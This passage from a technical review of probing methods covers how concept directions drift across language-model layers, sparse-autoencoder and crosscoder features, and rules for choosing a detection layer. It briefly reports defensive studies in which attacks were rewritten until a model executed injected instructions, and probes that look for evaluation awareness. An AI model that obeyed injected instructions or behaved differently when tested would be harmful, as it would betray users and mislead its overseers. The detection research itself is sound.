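Their measure of transfer was strict, counting a prediction as correct only if all 27 answers about a digit were right. If each answer were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all 27 would be right only 44% of the time. The measure also depends on thresholds. When they applied the same probes at later points in a solution, the exact-match score fell towards zero while the AUROC in the middle layers stayed at 1.0, so the break at layer 4 might look less sharp in AUROC. Transfer among layers 4 to 7 passes the strict test, but it spans only three steps. If the direction turned by 27 degrees at each step, the cosine between layers 4 and 7 would still be about 0.7, so this good transfer is compatible with rotation at the rate found for mathematical concepts.

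### Directions that turn

The mathematical concepts Gangloff studied are a clear case of rotation, because they stay readable while their directions turn by about 27 degrees per layer. In the 28-layer model, directions extracted separately at each layer distinguished a concept's texts from the others with an average AUROC of 0.73 at layer 8, 0.75 at layer 16 and 0.77 at layer 24. If the cosines between adjacent layers multiply, the cosine between the layer-8 and layer-24 directions would be only about 0.15.

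The risk-taking directions studied by Kocielnik and colleagues turned faster, losing nearly all cosine similarity to their earlier versions within eight layers. The one exception was the direction built from a risk-taking persona. For most of the others, the researchers took the activation at the last token of a prompt, but for the persona they averaged activations over the model's own responses. Averaging removes much of what is specific to one token position and keeps what the whole response has in common, such as its vocabulary and tone. The persona direction may have persisted because of the concept itself or because of the averaging. The researchers measured similarity only across the middle band of layers where they injected the directions.

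Gilg and colleagues found rotation followed by persistence. They trained preference probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B, from layer 2 to layer 59, so neighbouring probes were about three layers apart. The probes formed two loose families, an early one from layers 2 to 17 and a late one from layer 29 on, which were nearly perpendicular to each other. Within the late family, every pair of probes had a cosine of at least 0.5, and neighbours had at least 0.8. Preference could be predicted at every layer tested. The correlation between predicted and actual preferences was about 0.6 at layer 2 and peaked at 0.825 at layer 32 for probes on the token that ends the user's turn.

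Transfer followed the same pattern. A late probe worked almost as well at other late layers as at its own, but early probes did poorly at late layers, and late probes did poorly at early ones. An early component that survived intact could have kept the early probe working, so later layers must have removed that component, reversed it or buried it under unrelated variation. The paper describes preference as "a single axis held stable across most of the network", which fits the layers from about 26 on but not the first 40% of the model. The early probes may also have found a different feature, such as the task's topic. Topic predicts some of the model's preferences, and a probe could detect it before the model had evaluated the task.

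*Representations in Motion* (2026) uses "rotation" differently, to mean a falling cosine between the directions found under two conditions at the same layer. Its figures measure divergence between conditions, so they are not comparable with the cosines here.

### Is the drift a small random walk?

Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Principal Paths*, offer a theory of why a concept direction should stay stable. They suppose that the direction is already present in the input embeddings and that the layers mostly pass it on, turning it a little each time. In the worst case, all the turns go the same way. At 5.7 degrees a layer, 32 layers would then turn the direction by about 182 degrees. If the turns are independent, the direction follows a random walk, in which the expected squared angle grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the typical total is

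$$\sqrt{32} \times 5.7^\circ \approx 32^\circ$$

They call this estimate consistent with the stability seen in practice, but the 5.7 degrees is an illustrative value (0.1 radians), and the turns they measured are much larger. Across four models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, they found average cosines of 0.785 to 0.881 between adjacent layers, or turns of about 28 to 38 degrees. Gangloff's 27 degrees is just below that range.

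A random walk with the measured turn of 27 degrees per layer would leave almost nothing of the original orientation by the end of the network. The square-root rule works only for small total angles, because a random walk in a high-dimensional space levels off near 90 degrees. Multiplying the cosines is more accurate for larger turns. With 5.7-degree turns, the cosine after 32 layers is $0.995^{32} \approx 0.85$, which corresponds to about 32 degrees, as the theory predicts. With 27-degree turns, the cosine is about 0.025, or 89 degrees.

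Some of the data fit the form of a random walk better than they fit its step size. If turns are independent, the cosine between directions four layers apart should be the fourth power of the cosine between adjacent layers. Gangloff's adjacent-layer cosines for the concepts held out of the map fit were 0.87–0.96, which predicts 0.57–0.85 at four layers. The measured values were 0.58–0.79. For the risk-taking directions, a cosine of 0.5 at two layers predicts 0.06 at eight, which also matches the measurement. However, a constant step cannot account for Gemma's late preference probes. At 27 degrees a layer, their cosine across 30 layers would be about 0.03, but it was at least 0.5.

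The table converts each result into an average turn per layer, assuming that every turn is towards a new dimension.

| Study and concept | How the direction was found | Measured cosine | Turn per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues, preference, late layers | Regression probe | At least 0.5 over up to 30 layers | At most 12° |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, risk-taking persona | Difference in means over response tokens | 0.4–0.5 at 14–16 layers | 17–21° |
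| Gangloff, mathematical concepts | Difference in means at the last token | 0.88–0.90 at one layer | 26–28° |
| Tian and colleagues, concept pairs | Main axis of paired differences | 0.785–0.881 at one layer | 28–38° |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, other risk-taking directions | Mostly difference in means at the last prompt token | About 0.5 at two layers | 45° |

Tian and colleagues also prove a bound on the turn at each layer, but its conditions hold only weakly in their data. They take the difference between the activations of each pair of contrasting prompts, and define the concept direction as the axis along which those differences have the greatest combined squared length. Let $\sigma_1$ be the strength of the differences along this axis and $\sigma_2$ their strength along the next strongest one. The bound is then roughly

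$$\sin(\text{turn}) \le \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 - \sigma_2}\,(\text{sum of three disturbances})$$

The disturbances are the average turning effect of the layer, the variation between prompts, and the error in treating the layer as linear. The theory requires $\sigma_1$ to be much larger than $\sigma_2$, but the average ratio was only 1.59 to 1.83. At Llama 3.1-8B's ratio of 1.76, the disturbances would have to sum to less than 0.043 to guarantee a turn below 5.7 degrees. Above 0.43, the bound on the sine of the turn exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the turn.

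When the two strengths are close, the estimated axis can also turn towards the second one for reasons unrelated to the concept. An experiment in the same paper put a long, nearly identical prefix before every prompt. The ratio for Llama fell from 1.76 to 1.31, and the average cosine between adjacent layers fell from 0.847 to 0.763, which adds about 8 degrees to the turn. The paper uses the drop as evidence for its theory. The drop also shows how much the choice of prompts can change the measured drift in a single model, although the prefix may have altered the prompts in other ways too.

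### Features followed across layers

The cosine between a concept's directions at two layers does not show whether one feature rotated or a different one replaced it. Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed comparison. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of vectors, usually many more than the residual stream has coordinates, and represents each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each vector is a candidate feature. Researchers train a separate autoencoder at each layer and look for pairs of vectors from different layers with a high cosine.

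*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to trace where each feature comes from. It compares a feature's vector with features in the previous layer's residual stream and in the outputs of the current layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. A close match only in the previous residual stream suggests that the feature was carried over. If a block's output also matches, the block has probably processed an existing feature. If only a block's output matches, the feature is probably new. If there is no close match anywhere, the feature's origin remains unexplained.

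The 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B fell into three ranges. In layers 0 to 5, the origin of many features was uncertain. Layers 6 to 15 had a fairly stable mix of origins. In layers 16 to 25, more features came from the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the feed-forward blocks. The matches between features reflected some causal influence. Removing a feature's closest predecessor from the activations switched off the later feature much more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest.

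*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measured how many features persist from layer to layer in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 Small, 86.8% of layer-0 features had no close match at layer 1. Only 16.0% of layer-1 features lacked one at layer 2, and 60–70% of features persisted at each later step. In Gemma-2-2B, the share without a match was 82.8% at the first step, 51.9% at the second, and below 5% at later ones. Both models therefore replace most of their features at the first step. The study connects this with layer 0 encoding each token's identity before attention brings in information from other tokens. The number probes also failed to transfer to and from the first layer.

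A "close match" in this study meant a cosine of at least 0.3, which allows the two vectors to be 72 degrees apart. A feature that turned by 27 degrees at every layer would count as a close match from each layer to the next, yet after ten layers its cosine with its original direction would be only about 0.3. Therefore, the low turnover in Gemma's later layers is evidence against rapid fragmentation there, but not against rotation.

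The autoencoders can also create apparent turnover. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of dictionaries from the same layer, with the same number of features but different limits on how many could be active at once. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, 76% of the features had a match in dictionaries of 512 features, 72% in dictionaries of 4,096, and 50% in dictionaries of 32,768. Changing one training setting was therefore enough to leave a quarter to a half of the features unmatched. GPT-2 Small's 60–70% persistence in the later layers is in the same range. The thresholds and models differ, so this doesn't establish that all of GPT-2's turnover is an artefact, but it isn't safe to assume that every unmatched feature has vanished.

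A second measure in the GPT-2 study gave a similar result. The spaces spanned by the features had an alignment of only 0.26 between layers 0 and 1, but above 0.9 between later pairs of adjacent layers. Two dictionaries can cover nearly the same space while dividing it into different features. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) also found that matching across layers depends on the autoencoders' sparsity, and that matching all the features became harder once more than 100 were active at a time. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns that dictionaries trained on one layer at a time tend to represent the same feature as a separate item at each layer.

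Crosscoders address this problem directly. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them in what they describe as a preliminary research note. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for many layers:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} f + b^{\ell}$$

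Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $f$ lists how active each feature is at a given token. Each feature has one activity value shared by all layers, but a separate output vector at each layer, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$. A single crosscoder feature can therefore describe a concept that rotates, because its output vectors can turn from layer to layer. If the concept fragments, one feature's vectors should shrink towards zero at some depth while another's grow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also says that one crosscoder feature can capture a pattern that persists or varies across layers.

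A crosscoder can make the opposite mistake and merge two different mechanisms into one feature. This may happen when both mechanisms respond to the same training texts, because a feature has one activity value for all layers. In Marks and Tegmark's affirmative city statements, for example, truth would be hard to separate from a close association between a city and a country. The crosscoder would learn separate features for them only if it were trained on texts where one is present without the other, such as negated statements.

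A concept can also have several parts within a single layer. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma's layer-32 activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Each new probe still predicted preferences well on tasks from the same distribution as the training data, but accuracy on a topic missing from that data collapsed after the first removal. The later directions mostly reflected particular topics. Even so, the second direction tracked preferences under 20 persona prompts almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58.

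Kniazev and Fijalkow also trained probes on the Sudoku model to tell whether a digit was still possible in a cell, and these were fully accurate in layers 4 to 6. For the same digit, the probes for two cells had a cosine near zero if the cells shared no row, column or box, about 0.33 if they shared one of these, and 0.65 if they shared two. These values are close to those expected if each cell's vector is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for its row, column and box. Even a fully accurate probe therefore gave one direction for something the model stores in three parts. If those parts changed separately across the layers of a larger model, the probe's direction would seem to rotate.

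### Blocks of layers

Several studies found that drift is uneven, with ranges of similar layers separated by faster change. In all four of Gangloff's models, the cosines between layers formed three blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth. Laptev and colleagues describe ranges in Gemma 2 2B with boundaries at about 23% and 62%, but these are based on where features originate rather than on concept directions. In Gemma-3-27B, the early family of preference probes ends at 27% of the depth, and the late family begins at 47%. The Sudoku representation appears halfway through its model. The agreement is only suggestive, because few studies have looked for blocks systematically and some of these boundaries were read off a plot.

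The first boundary probably marks where the model finishes assembling the concept at the token being measured. The AUROC of Gangloff's last-token directions plateaued after about a quarter of the depth. The risk-taking directions settle in a similar way. Among the directions that change what a model reports about itself, Kocielnik and colleagues found that different construction methods gave unrelated vectors at about 25% of the depth and similar ones by 50%, with little further convergence.

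The AUROC plateau continues through the 70% boundary to the second-to-last layer, so readability does not change comparably there. One possible explanation is that the directions turn towards the model's output. For each concept in a 64-layer model, Gangloff computed the direction that most increases the logit of the concept's name, or of the name's first token. He then checked whether the concept's own vector was closer to this direction than to the corresponding directions for 11 other concepts. For technical mathematical concepts, it was closer 6% of the time at layer 20, 19% at layer 40 and 64% at layer 60, compared with 8% by chance. The rise is consistent with a late change from representing what a text is about to preparing the next word, but no experiment has tied it to the boundary.

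Layers still seem able to use one another's representations despite drift within a block. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites work in which models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy after researchers deleted or swapped adjacent layers. A layer that normally receives the output of layer 13 can evidently use the output of layer 12. With a cosine of about 0.9 between adjacent layers, most of a concept's signal would still lie along the direction that the next layer normally uses.

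### Concept, estimator or model

Differences between models explain little of the disagreement about how fast directions turn. Gangloff found nearly identical cosines in four models from two families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tian and colleagues, using a single method, found a wider spread, from 28 degrees per layer in Mistral-7B to 38 in Wizard-Vicuna-30B. But the same model can give very different results in different studies. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine between adjacent layers in Tian and colleagues' data was about 0.85, which compounds to 0.72 over two layers. Kocielnik and colleagues measured about 0.5 between risk-taking directions two layers apart in both models. Since the models were the same, they cannot be the main cause of this gap. The two studies differed in concept, prompts, estimator and range of layers, and the comparison does not show which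 of these matters most.

The choice of estimator clearly affects the results. The shared prefix raised the measured rotation by 8 degrees in one model, and the only risk-taking direction that persisted was also built from averaged responses. The stability of Gemma's late preference probes isn't directly comparable with the other results, because those directions are regression weights rather than differences in means.

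The most direct evidence that the concept itself affects how its direction changes across layers comes from comparing features within one model using one method. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that in GPT-2 Small, features that respond to a single token persisted across layers about 2.7 times as strongly as features that respond to a mixture of unrelated things, and changed direction less between layers 1 and 2. This fits the persistence of numbers, which are also tied to particular tokens. But mixed features may be harder for an autoencoder to learn consistently, so some of the gap could be estimation error.

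Most of the drift in the mathematics study seems to be a general property of the residual stream, since the pseudo-concepts drifted at the same rate as the real concepts. Sampling error in the real vectors is too small to explain the match. With a noise floor of about 0.82 for the full set of texts, error makes up roughly 18% of each vector's squared length. If the other 82% had stayed fixed while the error drifted at the pseudo-concepts' rate, the cosine between adjacent layers would have been about 0.98. Gangloff measured 0.88–0.90, so the concepts themselves must have drifted about as fast as arbitrary differences between texts.

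Concept directions can drift at the same rate without sharing a single rotation. The fitted maps between layers give a rough estimate of how much of the drift is shared. A predicted direction misses a share $1 - \cos^2$ of the actual direction's squared length, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the two. For layers four apart, predicting no change misses 0.66 at the lower ends of the measured cosine ranges and 0.38 at the upper ends. Using the fitted map reduces these shares to 0.38 and 0.17. A shared rotation therefore accounts for about half of the change, and the figures for adjacent layers give about the same share. The rest is specific to each concept or is noise. Shared sampling error may have inflated the estimate of the shared half.

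No one has yet run this kind of comparison for the risk-taking persona or the late preference direction. For the persona, a researcher could split the model's responses into two random groups, average each group's activations over the same tokens, and track the difference between the two averages across layers. If that arbitrary direction also kept a cosine of 0.4–0.5 over 15 layers, the persistence would come from the averaging, not the persona.

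## Choosing a layer for detection from probe accuracy

A detector needs only one layer where a probe reliably separates the examples in new data. Researchers usually look for it by training a separate probe at every layer and comparing their scores. This takes little compute, because running the model over the texts once gives the activations at every layer. But when many layers score almost the same, the highest score is weak evidence that its layer is the best, and a high score may come from the wording of the examples rather than the concept.

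### The accuracy-by-layer curve

To draw the curve, a researcher splits labelled texts into training and validation sets, saves the activation at the same token position in every layer, trains the same kind of probe at each layer and plots the validation scores against depth. Most curves rise, level off and fall slightly at the end. For Gangloff's mathematical concepts, the average AUROC was 0.65–0.67 after the first layer, 0.72–0.79 on the plateau and 0.66–0.74 at the last layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar rise and plateau for probes that identify prompts on which a 70-billion-parameter model's answers derail. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20 and 0.83–0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

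Probe accuracy rises at the layers where the concept becomes linearly readable at the chosen token. The model may have computed the concept there, or an attention block may have copied it from an earlier token. A plateau is expected because the residual stream carries information forward. Accuracy probably falls in late layers because the model is preparing its next token, which adds variation unrelated to the concept.

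Early work took the layer where probe accuracy rises as the depth at which a model acquires a concept. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained probes at every layer of nine Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models on nine datasets. They defined a "jump point", the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times the previous layer's, and a "converging point", the last layer whose accuracy is within 3% of the previous layer's. Accuracy on statements about city locations rose sharply in the lower layers, while accuracy on two reasoning datasets peaked in the middle layers and then fell. They concluded that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers.

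That conclusion is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues classed a dataset as easy if probes reached high accuracy on it in the early or middle layers. Their definitions also give odd results for some curves. A curve that starts at 0.95 can never have a jump point, and by their formula, one that levels off at 30% of the depth and stays flat converges at the last layer. Jin and colleagues also observed that different models had similar curves on the same dataset, but later studies found exceptions.

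One exception comes from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), which fitted detectors for harmful requests at every layer of 12 models. In three model families, AUROC was flat across layers, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. In Qwen2.5, detectors that project activations onto a single direction fell below an AUROC of 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, but reached 0.975 at layer 22. Another kind of detector stayed above 0.95 between layers 2 and 20, so harmful intent was readable at those layers too. How AUROC varies across layers therefore depends on the type of probe as well as on the model.

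Probe accuracy can also rise twice across the layers. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, at the position where the model was about to answer a question about the word. Accuracy had an early bump at about 10% of the depth, which was similar in every model. It rose again past the halfway point, and much further in larger models. The best-scoring layer could therefore reflect the early signal in a small model and the late one in a large model, so comparing the two scores would be misleading.

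### Word cues at the embedding layer

Layer 0 of the curve is the embedding, the token vectors before any attention or feed-forward block has changed them. A high score there means that the words alone identify the class. Leung (2026) demonstrates this in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, using Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model. The first probe separated positive from negative adjectives in fixed templates. Its accuracy on adjectives absent from the training set was 1.000 at the embedding and stayed near that through all the layers. The embedding of "glorious" is close to that of "wonderful", so the probe could classify new adjectives from their embeddings alone.

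For the second probe, Leung chose a label that no single word reveals. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" were positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" were negative. Suppose a linear probe adds up a score for each word, $p$ for "wonderful", $q$ for "terrible" and $n$ for "not", and calls a phrase positive if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. It would need

$$p > t, \qquad q + n > t, \qquad p + n < t, \qquad q < t$$

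The first two conditions require $p + q + n$ to be greater than $2t$ and the last two require it to be less than $2t$, so no such probe exists. Accuracy was 0.500 at the embedding, rose unevenly to 0.88 at layer 5 and reached 1.000 at layer 8. Both probes reached a perfect score, but only the second probe's score is evidence that the model combines the words.

A probe that scores at chance at the embedding may still rely on word cues in later layers. Gangloff's last-token directions scored at chance there because a text's last token reveals little about its topic, but the first attention block can bring in information from all the other words. A classifier that used only word statistics reached an AUROC of 0.98, higher than any layer of any model. The baseline should therefore use the whole text, not only the token that the probe reads.

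Acharya and colleagues compared each probe with a baseline, the best of several predictors that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length and the set of letters in it. At first, probes for how often a given letter occurs in a word outperformed this baseline in only 2 of the 16 models, because longer words tended to contain the letter more often. After the researchers rebuilt the word list to remove such shortcuts, the probes outperformed the baseline in 14 models.

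An untrained network is another useful baseline. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) studied models that process numbers written in base 8. Probes recovered a number's remainder after division by 8 perfectly from both the raw digits and a randomly initialized network, because the remainder is the last digit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* instead used a small trained model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama that had never produced the answers in question. Its probe reached 0.72, because the prompts that derail the large model tend to be ambiguous and even a small model represents ambiguity. The evidence about the large model is therefore its 14-point margin over this baseline.

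A peak in the first few layers needs the same checks. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to look for signs that models can tell a test from ordinary use. The probes did best at layer 3 in Gemma-3-27B and layer 2 in Qwen-2.5-32B, earlier than in most of the other models. The paper suggests that these two models may have seen evaluation datasets during training. Or the test prompts may differ in wording from the others, which a probe could detect in the earliest layers.

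### Control tasks, and information the model does not use

A probe can also succeed because it has enough adjustable weights to memorize its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. In a control task, each word gets a random label, so a probe can do well only by memorizing which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is then

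$$\text{selectivity} = \text{score on the real task} - \text{score on the control task}$$

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them.

The control should match the shortcut that a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into a run that answers directly. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the second control by an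 average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

A probe can have high selectivity and still rely on word cues. Leung's adjective probe had a selectivity of up to 0.73, with shuffled labels as the control, although the embedding already contained all the information the probe used. Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, the control scored at most 0.27 there, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, which shows how noisy a single shuffle can be. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used 200 shuffles, which gives a much better estimate of the range of scores chance can produce. If the control score is near chance at every layer, as one would hope with a linear probe and enough data, subtracting it is unlikely to change which layer ranks first.

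Neither kind of baseline shows whether the model uses the information. In Chameleon-7B, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) distinguished spatial navigation problems from logic problems almost perfectly at every layer, largely because the two sets use different words. Yet interventions had an effect only in a narrow range of layers around layer 5. In part of a second model, BAGEL, the information was readable in only some layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

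The same gap appears in security, where a model can carry out an attack even though its activations contain enough information to detect it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. They then used another model to rewrite the attacks until they had 500 runs in which Qwen3-8B carried out the injected instructions. A probe still identified the turns that came after an injection with an AUROC of 0.999.

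### Why the highest-scoring layer is a weak choice

When a curve has a plateau, small errors determine which layer scores highest. Gangloff recomputed the curve of a 64-layer model 30 times, each time on a random half of the texts. The best layer was 24 in 10 of the runs and 60 in the other 20. Half the data gives noisier scores than all of it, but these layers are far apart, at 38% and 94% of the model's depth. At the rate these concepts' directions turn, the directions at the two layers would have a cosine similarity of about 0.015, roughly the level of unrelated vectors. Two researchers with equally good samples could therefore end up with unrelated directions for the same concept. In a smaller model, the best layer stayed between 23 and 25.

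Choosing the layer with the highest score also makes the result look better than it is. Suppose several layers have the same true score, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the highest measured score then exceeds the true one by $1.27\sigma$ for 6 layers, $1.63\sigma$ for 12 and $2.07\sigma$ for 32, an excess called selection optimism. The errors are usually correlated, because all the layers process the same texts. A correlation of $\rho$ between every pair of errors multiplies the excess by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With 12 layers and $\sigma = 0.012$, the excess is about 0.020 if the errors are independent, and 0.006 if their correlation is 0.9.

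Acharya and colleagues probed 12 layers per model and compared the highest score with the score they got by choosing the layer on separate data. The difference, called optimism, was 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. To choose the layer on separate data, they divided the examples into three folds and, for each test fold, chose the layer that scored best on the other two.

As they acknowledge, this separation is incomplete. The probe scored on B was trained on A and C, so fold A had some influence on the choice of layer. A fully nested procedure sets A aside first and cross-validates every layer within B and C. It then trains a new probe at the chosen layer on B and C together, and only then scores it on A.

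The folds must also keep related examples together. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, kept both members of each contrasting pair in the same fold when choosing layers for detecting deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) split the data for its code-correctness probes by programming problem, so that all solutions to a problem stayed on the same side of the split.

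Leakage between folds can distort the choice of layer much more than selection optimism. Acharya and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-8B to predict a word's most frequent letter. With about 100 words split at random, it reached perfect accuracy, peaking at layer 2. The same words appeared in both training and testing, so the probe could memorize them. When each word was kept in a single fold, accuracy fell to 0.358, compared with 0.309 for always guessing the most common letter. With a much larger set of words, also split by word, accuracy was 0.845 against a baseline of 0.256, so there was a real signal that the smaller set had been too small to show.

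### How the ranking changes on shifted data

Validation data usually resemble the training set. When the test data differ in topic, task or format, layers that scored equally well in validation can perform differently. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Their score measures how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as one discards the answers the probe rates least likely to be correct. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random ranking scores 0, and a ranking worse than random scores below 0.

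On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 and a final-layer probe 0.54 when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. When the training data came from a different task, they scored 0.35 and −0.14. For Gemma-2-9B, the middle and final layers scored almost the same within one dataset (0.58 and 0.56), but 0.30 and 0.06 with training data from a different task. Scores for very early layers also fell sharply when the task changed.

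These probes were unreliable even at the better layer. The probability that Llama assigned to its own answer, which needs no probe, scored 0.57 on short answers, higher than the middle-layer probe scored in any shifted setting. Stacey and colleagues found that new probes trained on the new data could still do well, so the information was evidently still present but no longer lay along the old probe's direction.

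Late layers are also fragile in image models. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that the final layers of a vision transformer did worse the further the new images were from its original training data.

The best layer for detection can be far from the middle. Dong and colleagues tested prompt-injection probes on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from the training data, and the best layers ranged from almost the first to almost the last.

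| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% | 0.934 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% | 0.936 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% | 0.979 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% | 0.948 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 83% | 0.977 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 88% | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 94% | 0.976 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92 of 93 | 99% | 0.960 |

Choosing the exact best layer matters less when many layers score nearly as well. In a comparison of token positions, Qwen3-8B had an average AUROC of 0.948 across all layers and 0.976 at the best one, so most layers would have worked well. At the same position in Qwen3.5-9B, the average was 0.718 and the best was 0.926. This difference did not appear in scores on the training data, which averaged 0.98 in both models.

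Dong and colleagues used the test data to choose the layers in the table, because they wanted to describe where the signal was strongest. For a probe intended for deployment, they recommend choosing the layer on a small, separate calibration set and fixing it before the final test.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) instead fixed a middle layer before testing. In new applications, this layer was best for Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss and Gemma-4. It scored 0.04 below the best layer for two Nemotron models and 0.08 below for Qwen3.5, whose best layers were early. The two studies' results agree for Qwen3.5 but not for Qwen3-8B, where this study found the peak in the middle and the other found it near the end. This study compared each attack with a clean copy of the same conversation, which removes many cues from the surrounding text. The best layer can therefore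 depend on the comparison, even when the model and the concept stay the same.

### Rules for choosing a layer

The simplest rule is to choose the layer with the highest validation score. This works well when the scores have a clear peak across layers and the detector will be used on data like the validation set. In a version of this rule, Bajwa and Poesio choose the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data and break ties by taking the earliest layer. But exact ties are rare, so when several layers score about the same, the choice still depends largely on noise.

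The one-standard-error rule selects the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of the highest. Statisticians use the same idea to prefer a simple model over a complex one that fits only slightly better. An earlier layer isn't simpler in that sense, but there is evidence that late layers often fail under distribution shift, which is the reason to prefer an earlier one. The rule can also select a layer so early that the probe depends on word cues. Excluding layers that don't clearly beat a text-only baseline reduces that risk.

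Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, proposed the Earliest Informative Layer. It is the first layer that satisfies

$$\text{AUROC}(\ell) - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)$$

where the scores come from validation data like the training data. The layer must keep 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. If no layer qualifies, the rule takes the middle one, but this can only happen if every layer scores below 0.5, since otherwise the best layer satisfies the condition itself.

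They designed the rule for cases where a probe could learn the wrong thing. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts might learn either what is true or what the model is about to say, because the two match in those prompts. On Bob's prompts, middle-layer probes usually still tracked the truth, while some late-layer probes followed the model's false answers.

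At the layers that this rule selected, the best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When the probe had trained only on easy questions and Bob's questions were hard, the method recovered 75% of the gap, reaching an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. These results show that the chosen layers worked, but not whether another rule would have chosen better ones. The argument for choosing an early layer is that later layers behave unpredictably.

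Probing at a fixed relative depth requires no search. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) suggests a depth of 60%. The study covered nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and 24 text-classification tasks. The best depth averaged 60%, but it was around 70% in Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. For a model whose $L$ layers are numbered from 0, the rule selects layer $0.6(L-1)$, rounded down. Probes at that layer achieved 86% of the improvement over the final layer that an exhaustive search could.

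Most of that improvement came from probing a different vector inside the layer: the 86% result used the output of the second normalization step, just before the feed-forward block. Probing this output raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points over the final residual stream, while probing the residual stream at 60% depth changed it by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, or about +0.5 on average. Odonnat and colleagues derived the 60% figure from the same benchmark they used to evaluate it. A depth of 60% is a reasonable default for classifying texts when labels are too scarce to search for the best layer, but none of the eight peaks in the prompt-injection table lies within 10 percentage points of it.

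The last rule chooses the layer with the best score on shifted data. This most directly tests how well a detector will work in deployment, provided the shift resembles the one that will occur there. The rule requires labelled examples from at least one other source, and a further set for the final test, because the chosen layer's score on the selection data is again optimistic. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* kept shifted examples out of its layer selection to measure how well probes transfer to data not used to tune them.

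Other methods choose a layer from the geometry of the activations, with few labels or none, or combine several layers in one detector.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher probes six layers of a 28-layer model and measures AUROC on validation data similar to the training data and on shifted data. The standard error of the validation AUROC is 0.012.

| Layer | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
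|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
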